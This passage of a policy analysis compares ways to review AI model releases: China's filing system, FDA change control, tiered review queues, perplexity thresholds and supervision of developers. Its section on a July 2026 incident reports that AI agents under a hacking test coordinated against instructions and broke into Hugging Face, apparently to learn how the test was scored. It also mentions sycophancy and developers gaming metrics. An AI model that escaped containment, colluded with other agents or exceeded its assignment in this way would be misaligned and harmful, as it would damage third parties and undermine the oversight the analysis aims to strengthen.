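The current national standard took effect on November 1, 2025, and CSET translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard is officially only recommended, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as the de facto benchmark for these filings.

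The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Twelve cover commercial wrongs, such as revealing trade secrets, and violations of people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

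Companies build three banks of test questions and then sample from them.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

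The third test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The test questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health.

Companies must update the question banks at least monthly and a list of at least 10,000 keywords weekly. Because they write their own questions, they could make the test too easy. The officials' own testing should limit this, but no official account describes what they ask. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected content control to be the priority.

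### Volume and waiting time

The yearly totals come from the regulator. Cui (2025) reports the figure for 2023, Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the figures for 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025. The last column counts applications that went through a lighter procedure, described below.

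| Period | New filings | Total filed | Total applications registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| To December 2023 | 64 | 64 | – |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 435 |
| January–October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 | 955 |

The pace of accepted filings also rose during 2026. The CAC accepted 48 in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, and nearly three times as many in September and October.

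At the 2026 pace, China completes about 600 filings a year, or 15 times the 40 reviews in the queueing example above. But most of the filed services aren't frontier models. A car company's voice assistant counts as one service, just like DeepSeek's chatbot. Provincial offices also share the work, so several reviews can go on at once.

The best evidence on waiting times comes from Beijing, which has about 30% of the country's filings, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that city officials said at a February 2026 press conference that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two. The officials were describing their own performance, and the report doesn't specify when the filing period starts or whether it includes the time a company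 spends fixing its model. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System*, a vendor's guide updated in May 2026, gives three to six months for a full filing, which may include more of the company's preparation.

A system can finish many reviews and still make each applicant wait. At China's autumn pace, about 130 services would be going through the process at any time if each filing took two months, and about 270 if each took four.

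Two months would take up most of the usual gap between flagship releases at OpenAI or Anthropic. It is also longer than the "few days or a few weeks" that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants any American review to take, as Carvao reported.

### Did filing slow launches, or is it routine?

Scholars disagreed early on about how strict the system was. In passages quoted by Bit Wise, Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials treated the process more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The lawyers' accounts fit Sheehan's description better, because they described companies repeatedly retraining a model until the CAC accepted its behaviour. If that is typical, the review is substantive, at least on content.

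The government publishes only successful filings, so how often officials send applicants back is unknown. One lawyer said a company couldn't really fail, since it could always adjust its model and try again, though some could be stuck doing this for a long time. In May 2024, the technology news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had completed a filing. Officials hadn't necessarily turned the others down, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned a public launch. Without those 60, the share with a filing is at most 56%.

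Decent evidence suggests that the system delayed launches in its first year. Only 64 services had filed by the end of 2023. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering full review only for high-risk models. The agency had already relaxed its security reviews of data exports that spring, partly because it couldn't keep up with applications. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' costs.

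An early removal of apps is weaker evidence. According to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), a leading app store said on July 31, 2023, that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the required licences. This was two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, and the apps were connected to a foreign model. The removal shows that the rules could keep products off the market, but not how long Chinese developers waited for a decision.

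By 2026, large companies were treating a filing as ordinary paperwork. On July 15 the CAC announced filings for phone-based AI services from seven manufacturers, including Apple, Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung. OPPO, another of the seven, called its filing a routine compliance step (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应*). An industry source added that a completed filing didn't mean the features were available to users yet. Companies may now be filing early enough that the review finishes before the product is ready, in which case a two-month wait would do little to delay a release.

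The process was probably a real obstacle in 2023 and early 2024 and has since become a predictable one. The rising totals alone can't prove this, because they would also rise if more companies applied and each waited just as long. Even if filing is routine for a phone manufacturer, it may not be for a small company. In *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, Sabio advises foreign companies to plan for filing from the start because it can affect a product's model, hosting and launch schedule.

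### Applications built on a filed model

A company that connects its product to a model with an existing filing can usually register the product with a local cyberspace office instead of making a full filing. Under the Guangzhou guide, these applicants still provide documents and test accounts, but they don't have to submit a safety assessment. Once the product is live, the company must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

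Most of the recent growth has come through this route. TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 120 new filings and 68 new registrations in May and June 2026. September and October had 133 filings and 224 registrations.

A company that uses someone else's model may still have to go through the full filing process. The Mercedes-Benz assistant runs on a model from Douyin, yet it passed both the Beijing review and the national one, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Apple's service also has its own filing, although Alibaba says its Qwen model will supply some of the features. Tech Jacks Solutions says companies need the full filing if they significantly modify a model, which might explain these cases.

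Some companies may skip registration. Zhu and Lü (2026) wrote in *企业AI备案了吗？* that businesses adding AI to customer service, marketing or training often give too little thought to whether they can simply launch it. The 955 registered applications are probably only some of those that should have been registered.

### When a filed model changes

Article 17 requires companies to update a filing when something changes, but it doesn't specify which changes count. Under the national standard, a company must repeat its own safety assessment after "important" updates and keep a record of it. The standard's section on updates doesn't define "important", so in practice the company largely decides which updates qualify. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how far China can enforce the stricter requirements when competition is intense and models change quickly.

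The CAC recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services were on its list. Developers must have updated far more than one of them in that time, so most updates either went ahead under the existing filing or appeared as new services. The changes that developers do file may have little to do with the model. In November, Apple completed a filing that extended its service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

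DeepSeek's chatbot was on the list of filed services by March 31, 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). DeepSeek has since released several new models, including V3.1 in August 2025 and later V4 Pro. The earlier filing probably covered them, but this can't be confirmed from the public totals, which count services rather than versions. The totals also don't show whether DeepSeek held a new model back while it talked to officials. Bit Wise found signs that the CAC stays in contact with companies after launch, so officials may check some updates informally.

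If an American law worked this way, OpenAI would have decided for itself whether the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was important enough to test again.

### Why the volume doesn't carry over to dangerous capabilities

The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. Broad categories such as endangering national security might cover some of a model's answers on these subjects. The standard also has developers check their models for backdoors and their software for security flaws, but those checks mainly protect the model from attackers.

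The required content tests are quick. If a person needed one minute to judge each answer, the 1,000 content questions and 600 refusal questions would take about 27 hours, or less than four working days. Documents, waiting and corrections must therefore take up most of a two-month filing. Tests for dangerous capabilities can take much longer than these content tests.

The pass mark would also be unsuitable. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That might be tolerable for rude remarks, but one working set of instructions for a biological weapon could cause a disaster. A sample of 1,000 is too small to find rare faults reliably. If a model gave a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 questions, the test would have about a 10% chance of finding one.

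*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that China could extend its existing assessments and monitoring to more severe risks. This is plausible because the CAC already sees services before launch and can keep them off the market. But the new tests would make each review longer and require different experts, so the CAC would probably have to reserve them for a small number of models. Its record of 133 filings in two months doesn't show how many of these longer reviews it could handle.

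## Can tiered review keep up with the release pace?

Tiered review gives large changes a full review and small ones a quick check. It could probably keep up with today's releases. Two or three review teams could handle 40 submissions a year if ten needed a full review and the rest needed only a few days each. Choosing those ten is harder, because no available measure reliably separates a harmless update from a dangerous one. The FDA has sorted changes to medical devices this way for decades, and it has let some bad changes through on its lighter review routes.

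### How the FDA handles changes to devices

Manufacturers keep changing a device after the FDA approves it, and the FDA can review a change through a supplement, an application that covers only that change. *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) reports that the FDA approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements for pacemakers, defibrillators and similar implants between 1979 and 2012, or about 76 supplements for each original.

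The right route depends mainly on what new data the company needs to show that the changed device is still safe and effective, according to the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*. These are the main routes for devices that went through premarket approval, the most demanding kind:

| Route | Typical change | What the company waits for |
|---|---|---|
| New application | A new generation of the device, or different patients | Full review |
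| Panel-track supplement | A major design change or new use that needs substantial clinical data | Full review, sometimes with outside advisers |
| 180-day supplement | A significant change to software, materials or design | In-depth review and approval |
| Real-time supplement | A minor change to software or design | Approval, after a joint meeting with the FDA |
| 30-day notice | A new manufacturing method | 30 days, unless the FDA objects |
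| Special supplement | A labelling or manufacturing change that improves safety | Confirmation that the change qualifies |
| Annual report | A change that doesn't affect safety, or one the FDA has exempted | Nothing |

A company filing a 180-day supplement can usually rely on the clinical data from the original approval and needs only new laboratory or animal tests. Rome and colleagues found that 23% of the 180-day supplements approved for heart implants from 2010 to 2012 included new data from patients.

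Under the FDA's conditions of approval, a company that submits a 30-day notice may sell the changed device 30 days after the agency receives it, unless the agency says the notice is inadequate. This applies only to changes in how the device is made, not to changes in its design. S.5616, the 2024 Senate bill, would have applied a similar default to entire new AI models.

Fees roughly indicate how much less work the lighter routes involve. In fiscal 2023, a large company paid $441,547 for an original application, $66,232 for a 180-day supplement and $7,065 for a 30-day notice, according to the industry group AdvaMed (2023).

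Companies also have to report each year on what they changed, including changes that needed no supplement. The FDA can withdraw approval if a company fails to meet this or any other postapproval condition, according to its *PMA Postapproval Requirements*. An AI authority could adopt the same annual reporting rule with little effort. OpenAI changed the model behind "chat-latest" five times between May and November 2026 without describing what was different. A regulator would have learned more from even a short yearly list of changes with test scores than from the public log.

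### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can also approve a set of future changes together with the device. A company that wants this submits a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the company plans to make;
- a protocol for making and testing them, with pass marks set in advance;
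- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will keep the device safe.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. If the company departs from the plan, for example by releasing an update that missed a pass mark, its product is in most cases illegal and the FDA can seize it. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version, applies to all three main routes to market for AI-enabled devices.

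An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps a nurse or doctor take ultrasound pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for later modifications. Because the software has a single purpose and cardiologists can judge whether the pictures are good enough for a diagnosis, it is fairly easy to write a test for an improved version before anyone builds it.

Something similar could work for routine updates to a chatbot. Suppose OpenAI had a plan covering changes to the tone and length of a model's answers. It would rerun agreed tests for hacking, biology and flattery on each update and could release it only if no score got worse by more than a set amount. The five changes to chat-latest might then have needed no applications. But the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have passed if the tests had not covered flattery.

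A plan is much less useful for a new flagship model. The FDA accepts a plan only if it finds each planned change acceptable, so the company must be able to describe the changes. OpenAI has said it often can't fully describe how a new version differs even after training it.

### What counts as a change under AI rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already has a lighter tier. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that went through a full risk assessment. To qualify, the new model must create no materially different way of causing the harm in question, score at most slightly higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and have no other known difference likely to raise the risk. A cheaper, smaller version of an existing model could meet these conditions, but a more capable flagship usually couldn't.

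The Code also requires a developer to update its model report, the document that explains why it considers the risks acceptable, when something materially undermines that explanation, such as new tools, more computing power for each answer, further training or a serious incident. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and report before offering the changed model. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic typically replace a flagship in ten weeks, so the six-month update will often come too late to matter. In all these cases, the developer makes the assessment itself and can release the model without waiting for approval from the EU's AI Office.

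Developers have written their own triggers for repeating safety tests. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests at every doubling of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework used a sixfold one. The spread suggests that none of the three had strong evidence for its number. Anthropic also set a time limit of six months, and Google DeepMind one of three months, so that improvements from further training wouldn't accumulate without a test. The companies have since revised these documents.

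American law is vaguer. California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but it doesn't define substantial modification. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned model as new if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The European Commission's guidelines treat a firm that modifies someone else's model as a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

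These thresholds solve Dean Ball's problem of who counts as a developer, since a small firm that adapts a model to its own paperwork would fall below them. But they are poor guides to danger, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little computing power.

### Computing power, benchmarks and direct tests

Computing power has the advantage that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. The most common threshold, 10^26 operations, already has. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, and some took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).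 They include models that advanced the frontier. S.5616 would have covered only models above 10^26 operations, so it might have missed most of Anthropic's releases this year.

Benchmarks are a more relevant trigger for review because they measure what a model can do, but they become less useful as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years later, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. If a law had required full review after a rise of five points over GPT-4, no later OpenAI model could have exceeded the threshold by much, however capable it was. An authority would have to keep replacing its benchmarks and work out how scores on the new ones compare with scores on the old ones.

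A dangerous-capability test measures what the authority cares about, such as whether a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test in which beginners attempt a simulated sequence of steps with and without the model. Many developers' safety frameworks already name capabilities that would be too dangerous without further safeguards.

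These trials are too slow to run on every update. Automated hacking tasks are quicker, but Anthropic reported in February 2026 that all of its own had become too easy for Opus 4.6. A test that every new model passes would send them all to full review, which is safe but would leave the authority with the queue it was trying to avoid.

### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI suggested a simpler yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens:

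log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × the sum of ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next

A lower number means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score about 0.69. Developers normally measure this number after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and they also call it pretraining loss.

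On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

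On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and suggested perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. The education-technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) argued in a commentary of the same title that this amounts to "saying there are no limits".

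Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. He also thought that a limit on perplexity would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods.

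OpenAI's own models support Kaplan's point about what perplexity doesn't capture. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A regulator sorting models by perplexity alone would have given most of OpenAI's releases in that period a light check, including its first reasoning models.

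The number fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. A developer would take about eleven months to cross a gap of 0.02, the width of Pachocki's window, at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. If each step of that size required new safeguards, developers would reach a new limit more often than they now release flagship models. The new rate is less certain than it looks, though, because OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code.

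Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. If one model uses twice as many tokens as another for the same text and predicts the whole text equally well, its log-perplexity per token is half as large. Measuring per character on a shared set of texts would fix most of this problem.

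Developers could also game the measure, which is a more serious problem. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens. An auditor would spot that trick immediately but might miss a subtler one. Auditors might have to read the training code and data, and retrain the model to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. That extra work would remove much of the appeal of a measure that is easy to compute.

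Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as one part of a slowdown. They worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once it was lifted or broken. A tier avoids this problem because a developer that enters a higher tier can continue as soon as it passes the review.

A large fall in perplexity is a good reason to give a model a full review, and it shows up before the developer has finished the model, so reviewers have time to prepare. Unchanged perplexity should never be enough by itself to justify a light check.

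The same goes for the other measures, so an authority would probably use several and give a full review to any model that triggered one. Using several measures catches more dangerous models but also raises more false alarms. If three independent measures each wrongly flagged 10% of harmless updates, together they would flag 27%, or about eight out of 30.

### The queue with two tiers

In the earlier example, 40 full reviews a year took 1,200 team-days, and with four teams the average wait was 27 days. If only ten models need the full 30 days and the other 30 models need five days each, the load falls to 300 + 150 = 450 team-days. One team would fall behind, but two would be busy 62% of the time, and the same queueing formula gives an average wait of about seven days.

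| Yearly submissions | Team-days | Teams | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 full | 1,200 | 4 | 82% | 27 days |
| 10 full, 30 light | 450 | 2 | 62% | 7 days |
| 10 full, 30 light | 450 | 3 | 41% | 1 day |
| The same, but 5 light reviews lead to full ones | 600 | 2 | 82% | 31 days |
| The same, but 5 light reviews lead to full ones | 600 | 3 | 55% | 3 days |
| 21 full, 19 light | 725 | 2 | 99% | Over 1,000 days |
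| 21 full, 19 light | 725 | 3 | 66% | 8 days |
| 21 full, 53 light | 895 | 4 | 61% | 2 days |

Two teams are enough only if most models are sorted correctly into light and full reviews. If reviewers discover partway through that five of the 30 models in light review need full reviews, the average wait rises from a week to a month. A third team, costing about $4.5 million a year, would cut that wait to three days.

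Ten full reviews may also be too few. The four leading American developers are releasing about 21 flagships a year, and flagships are the models most likely to need a full review. If all 21 were in the upper tier, two teams could barely keep up even in the long run, but three could manage comfortably.

The last row uses the widest count of releases, 74 a year. With tiered review, four teams would be enough instead of at least seven, and developers would wait about two days on average.

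The formula assumes that review lengths vary randomly around a single average. If full and light reviews each varied as widely as reviews did in the earlier example, the wait would rise from seven days to about 13. Developers with small changes would also resent waiting behind another developer's flagship model. Letting light reviews go first would cut their average wait to roughly three days and leave full reviews waiting eight or nine.

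### When small changes add up

A series of changes that each look minor can produce a very different product. If a light check allowed each update to raise a model's score on a hacking test by 5%, ten updates could raise it by 63%.

The FDA's 510(k) route, which compares each device with an older one, can produce long chains of comparisons. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the chain behind DePuy's ASR XL hip through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

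There are other cases like the hip. In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, Heneghan and colleagues (2017) traced the clearances of 61 mesh devices to two products, from 1985 and 1996. The 1996 product left the market in 1999 over safety problems, but devices descended from it stayed on sale.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) found that devices based on a seriously flawed predecessor had about six times the risk of a serious recall. Part of that increase is probably because some kinds of device are riskier than others, so the figure doesn't isolate the risk added by relying on a flawed predecessor.

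Supplements have the same weakness. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, reached the market as a supplement to an earlier approval, without a trial in patients. Medtronic stopped selling it in 2007 because the wires could fracture. By then, doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them.

The remedy is to compare each new version with the last one that had a full review, not just with its immediate predecessor. The law on change control plans has a similar rule. When another device is compared with one that has a plan, the FDA requires the comparison to use the version it authorised, before any changes under the plan. An AI authority could also require a full review of each developer's leading model at least every six months. For four developers, that would mean at most eight more full reviews a year in place of light ones, or 200 team-days. The extra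 work would probably be less, because most developers release a clearly better flagship within six months anyway.

### When developers classify their own changes

A light tier gives developers a reason to describe a change as minor. In China, where companies largely decide which updates are important, the regulator recorded one changed filing in two months.

American device makers also decide first whether a design change needs new clearance. In 2010 Olympus began selling a redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth to treat the bile ducts, after deciding that the new design didn't need its own clearance. The redesigned tip was very hard to clean, and hospitals linked the scopes to outbreaks of drug-resistant infection. The FDA later told Olympus that the design did need clearance, and cleared a modified version in January 2016. Olympus may have sincerely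 believed the change was minor. Honest mistakes of this kind are at least as likely with AI, since developers often don't know what a round of training has changed.

An authority could require a short notice for every change, with results from a fixed set of tests, and pick some of the light submissions at random for full review. Auditing three of 30 would take 75 more team-days, or about $900,000 a year. But a developer that mislabelled one update would face only a 10% chance of an audit. To deter deliberate cheating, the penalty would have to be more than ten times what the developer gained by avoiding review. The audits would be more useful for measuring how often honest developers misjudge their own changes, which nobody knows yet.

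### When the tools improve

Better agent software, more tools or more time to think can let a model finish tasks it used to fail, with no change to its weights. Neither perplexity nor a threshold based on training compute would reflect these gains.

The EU Code sensibly lists tools and the computing power used for each answer among the changes that can require a new report. An approval could likewise specify the tools and thinking time it covers, and a developer would have to submit any change that went beyond them. Reviewers would also need to test each model with the best software available, including other companies' software. If that added five days to each of the ten full reviews, the average wait with two review teams would rise from seven days to 11.

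This still doesn't cover tools that outsiders build after release, such as Auto-GPT. The developer can't submit a change that it didn't make and may not know about. The authority could retest a few widely used models each year with whatever tools had become popular, but it would find new dangers only after people had access to them.

### When a fix is urgent

If somebody finds a way around a model's safeguards on a Friday, the developer should be able to block it that evening without waiting for approval.

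The FDA's special supplement exists for this purpose, but it covers only stronger warnings, better quality controls and similar improvements to labelling or manufacturing. The company can make the change before the FDA approves it, but must wait for the FDA to confirm that it qualifies. Retraining a model to refuse more requests would be closer to a design change, which the supplement doesn't cover.

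For AI, the authority could let developers make certain changes immediately and report them within a few days. Returning to an approved version, switching off a tool and blocking a category of request are good candidates because each reduces what users can do with the model. Retraining is riskier because it can change behaviour unrelated to the fault. A developer that needed to retrain could restrict the model first, then submit the new version for a light review.

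Some emergency fixes will still do harm. Blocking questions about a software flaw, for example, also blocks questions from the people trying to repair it. Developers might also label an ordinary upgrade as a safety fix, so reviewers would need to check the changes afterwards. Ten such checks a year, at five days each, would take 50 team-days.

Together, these safeguards would use up much of the staff time that tiers save. With the eight periodic reviews, the three audits and the longer tool testing, the office would carry out 21 full reviews of 35 days each. The remaining 19 light reviews and ten checks on urgent fixes would bring the total to 880 team-days. The average wait would be about 20 days with three teams and about three days with four. Four teams left developers waiting 27 days when every model got a full review.

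## What would a check at public release miss?

A check at public release would miss harm that a model does while its developer is testing it or using it privately. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and refusing to allow a public release would not have stopped them. A release check also couldn't recall a model once people had downloaded its weights, and it would have little power over developers abroad. Supervising American developers year-round would help with what happens inside their companies, but would do little about downloaded or foreign models.

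### Before release

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often for programming and research. Little public information exists on how long developers use today's models internally before releasing them to the public. The six months or more that OpenAI spent on GPT-4 is a poor guide, because release schedules have changed a lot since 2023.

An approval law would probably lengthen this period, because a developer waiting two months for a decision could keep using the model, including to help build the next one.

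The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September, asking for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). They also complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents involving unreleased models.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym. Tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

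These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, and some agents wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their assignment.

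At least one of the models in the test, which OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model", was unreleased. Another was GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 20 organisations already had in preview when the test runs began on July 7 or 8. OpenAI released it to the public on July 9, and the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. The copies in the test may have had fewer safeguards than the version customers were using.

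The US government had tested GPT-5.6 before its public launch and allowed it. If agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol were among the attackers, a model that had just passed a government review took part in the attack. The internal model had not been launched, so a check at public release would not have covered it.

OpenAI published its own technical report in late August, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). At the Black Hat security conference, it had also described earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate those events or check OpenAI's report, so the public has only the company's account of them. But OpenAI did give the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of agents' actions, and they called the company "very forthcoming".

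A rule covering internal deployment might not have prevented the attack either, because OpenAI was testing these agents, not using them for its own work. If the law had required a hacking test before employees could use the model, someone would still have had to run that test, and the agents escaped during such a test. A useful check would have examined the test environment before OpenAI started thousands of agents in it. Axios reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee their agents will stay inside such environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to solve this.

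### After release

An approval applies to the version that reviewers examined. A check at the first release would miss later changes, such as OpenAI's updates to chat-latest, unless the law required developers to submit those changes for review.

The developer of an open model gives up control of it at release. When the government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic could shut it down because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody could have shut it down if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights. People who download an open model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, so reviewers would have to judge what others could turn it into as well as how it behaved in testing.

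A check before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones because it is the last chance to prevent harm. But the US review framework of August 2026 excludes open models.

Foreign developers are even harder to regulate. A US law could stop an American cloud company from offering an unapproved Chinese model, but it couldn't easily stop someone from downloading the weights from a server abroad. Defenders can learn from CAISI's tests of Chinese models after publication what attackers will soon be able to do, but the tests can't keep the models from spreading.

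### Supervising the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. A company might come under supervision once its annual spending on AI research or computing power passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier models.

They first argue that thresholds based on training compute are weak. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which had become much better at mathematics and programming by learning to think before answering. The smaller o1-mini, released with it, outperformed many frontier models in those subjects but was almost certainly trained with less compute than the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

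Even measuring the compute is difficult. If a training run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from an earlier checkpoint, a regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated work. If the developer used another model to write training data or find a better design, the regulator has to decide whether to count that compute too. Two states could answer these questions differently and end up covering different models.

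Regulators could instead test for dangerous abilities directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that people still disagree about what those are and how to measure them. Such abilities are also likely to emerge during training, before the developer has a finished model to submit. A regulator that supervised the whole company could monitor training as it happens, and could look for risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system.

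Fast releases strengthen the argument for supervising companies rather than individual models. The legal criteria for identifying dangerous models will need updating as training methods change, whereas the list of companies that spend billions of dollars on AI changes slowly. The number of leading American developers stayed at four from 2025 to 2026, even though they released more models in the second year. More releases would still add to a supervisor's work, because someone has to look at the new models, but the supervisor could choose which ones deserved attention.

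American law already treats banks and insurers this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that this approach is common in industries where risky products change quickly. FINRA, a private body under government supervision, oversees brokerage firms, and the Cato Institute says this arrangement "moves at the pace of the underlying industry". The Trump administration is considering a similar self-regulatory body for AI, according to the legal site Lawfare. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and critics worry that the industry would control it.

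California has a lighter version. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check what they say. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, supports this as a way to learn more about the risks before writing stricter rules. But it says SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", partly because AI may soon automate AI research. The report lists Ball, one of its advisers, as now working at OpenAI, which has an interest in how it is supervised. He wrote the entity-based paper before he worked there.

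### A sound company can still release a dangerous model

A company can follow good procedures and still release an unsafe product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. An examiner checking whether OpenAI had followed its procedures before the release might have found nothing wrong, because those procedures didn't test well enough for flattery. The same kind of check could miss a model that helps people make weapons in a way no one has thought to test.

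A law that covers only companies above a spending threshold could also miss a dangerous model. If cheaper training methods let a small firm build one, the law would not apply to that firm until it had grown.

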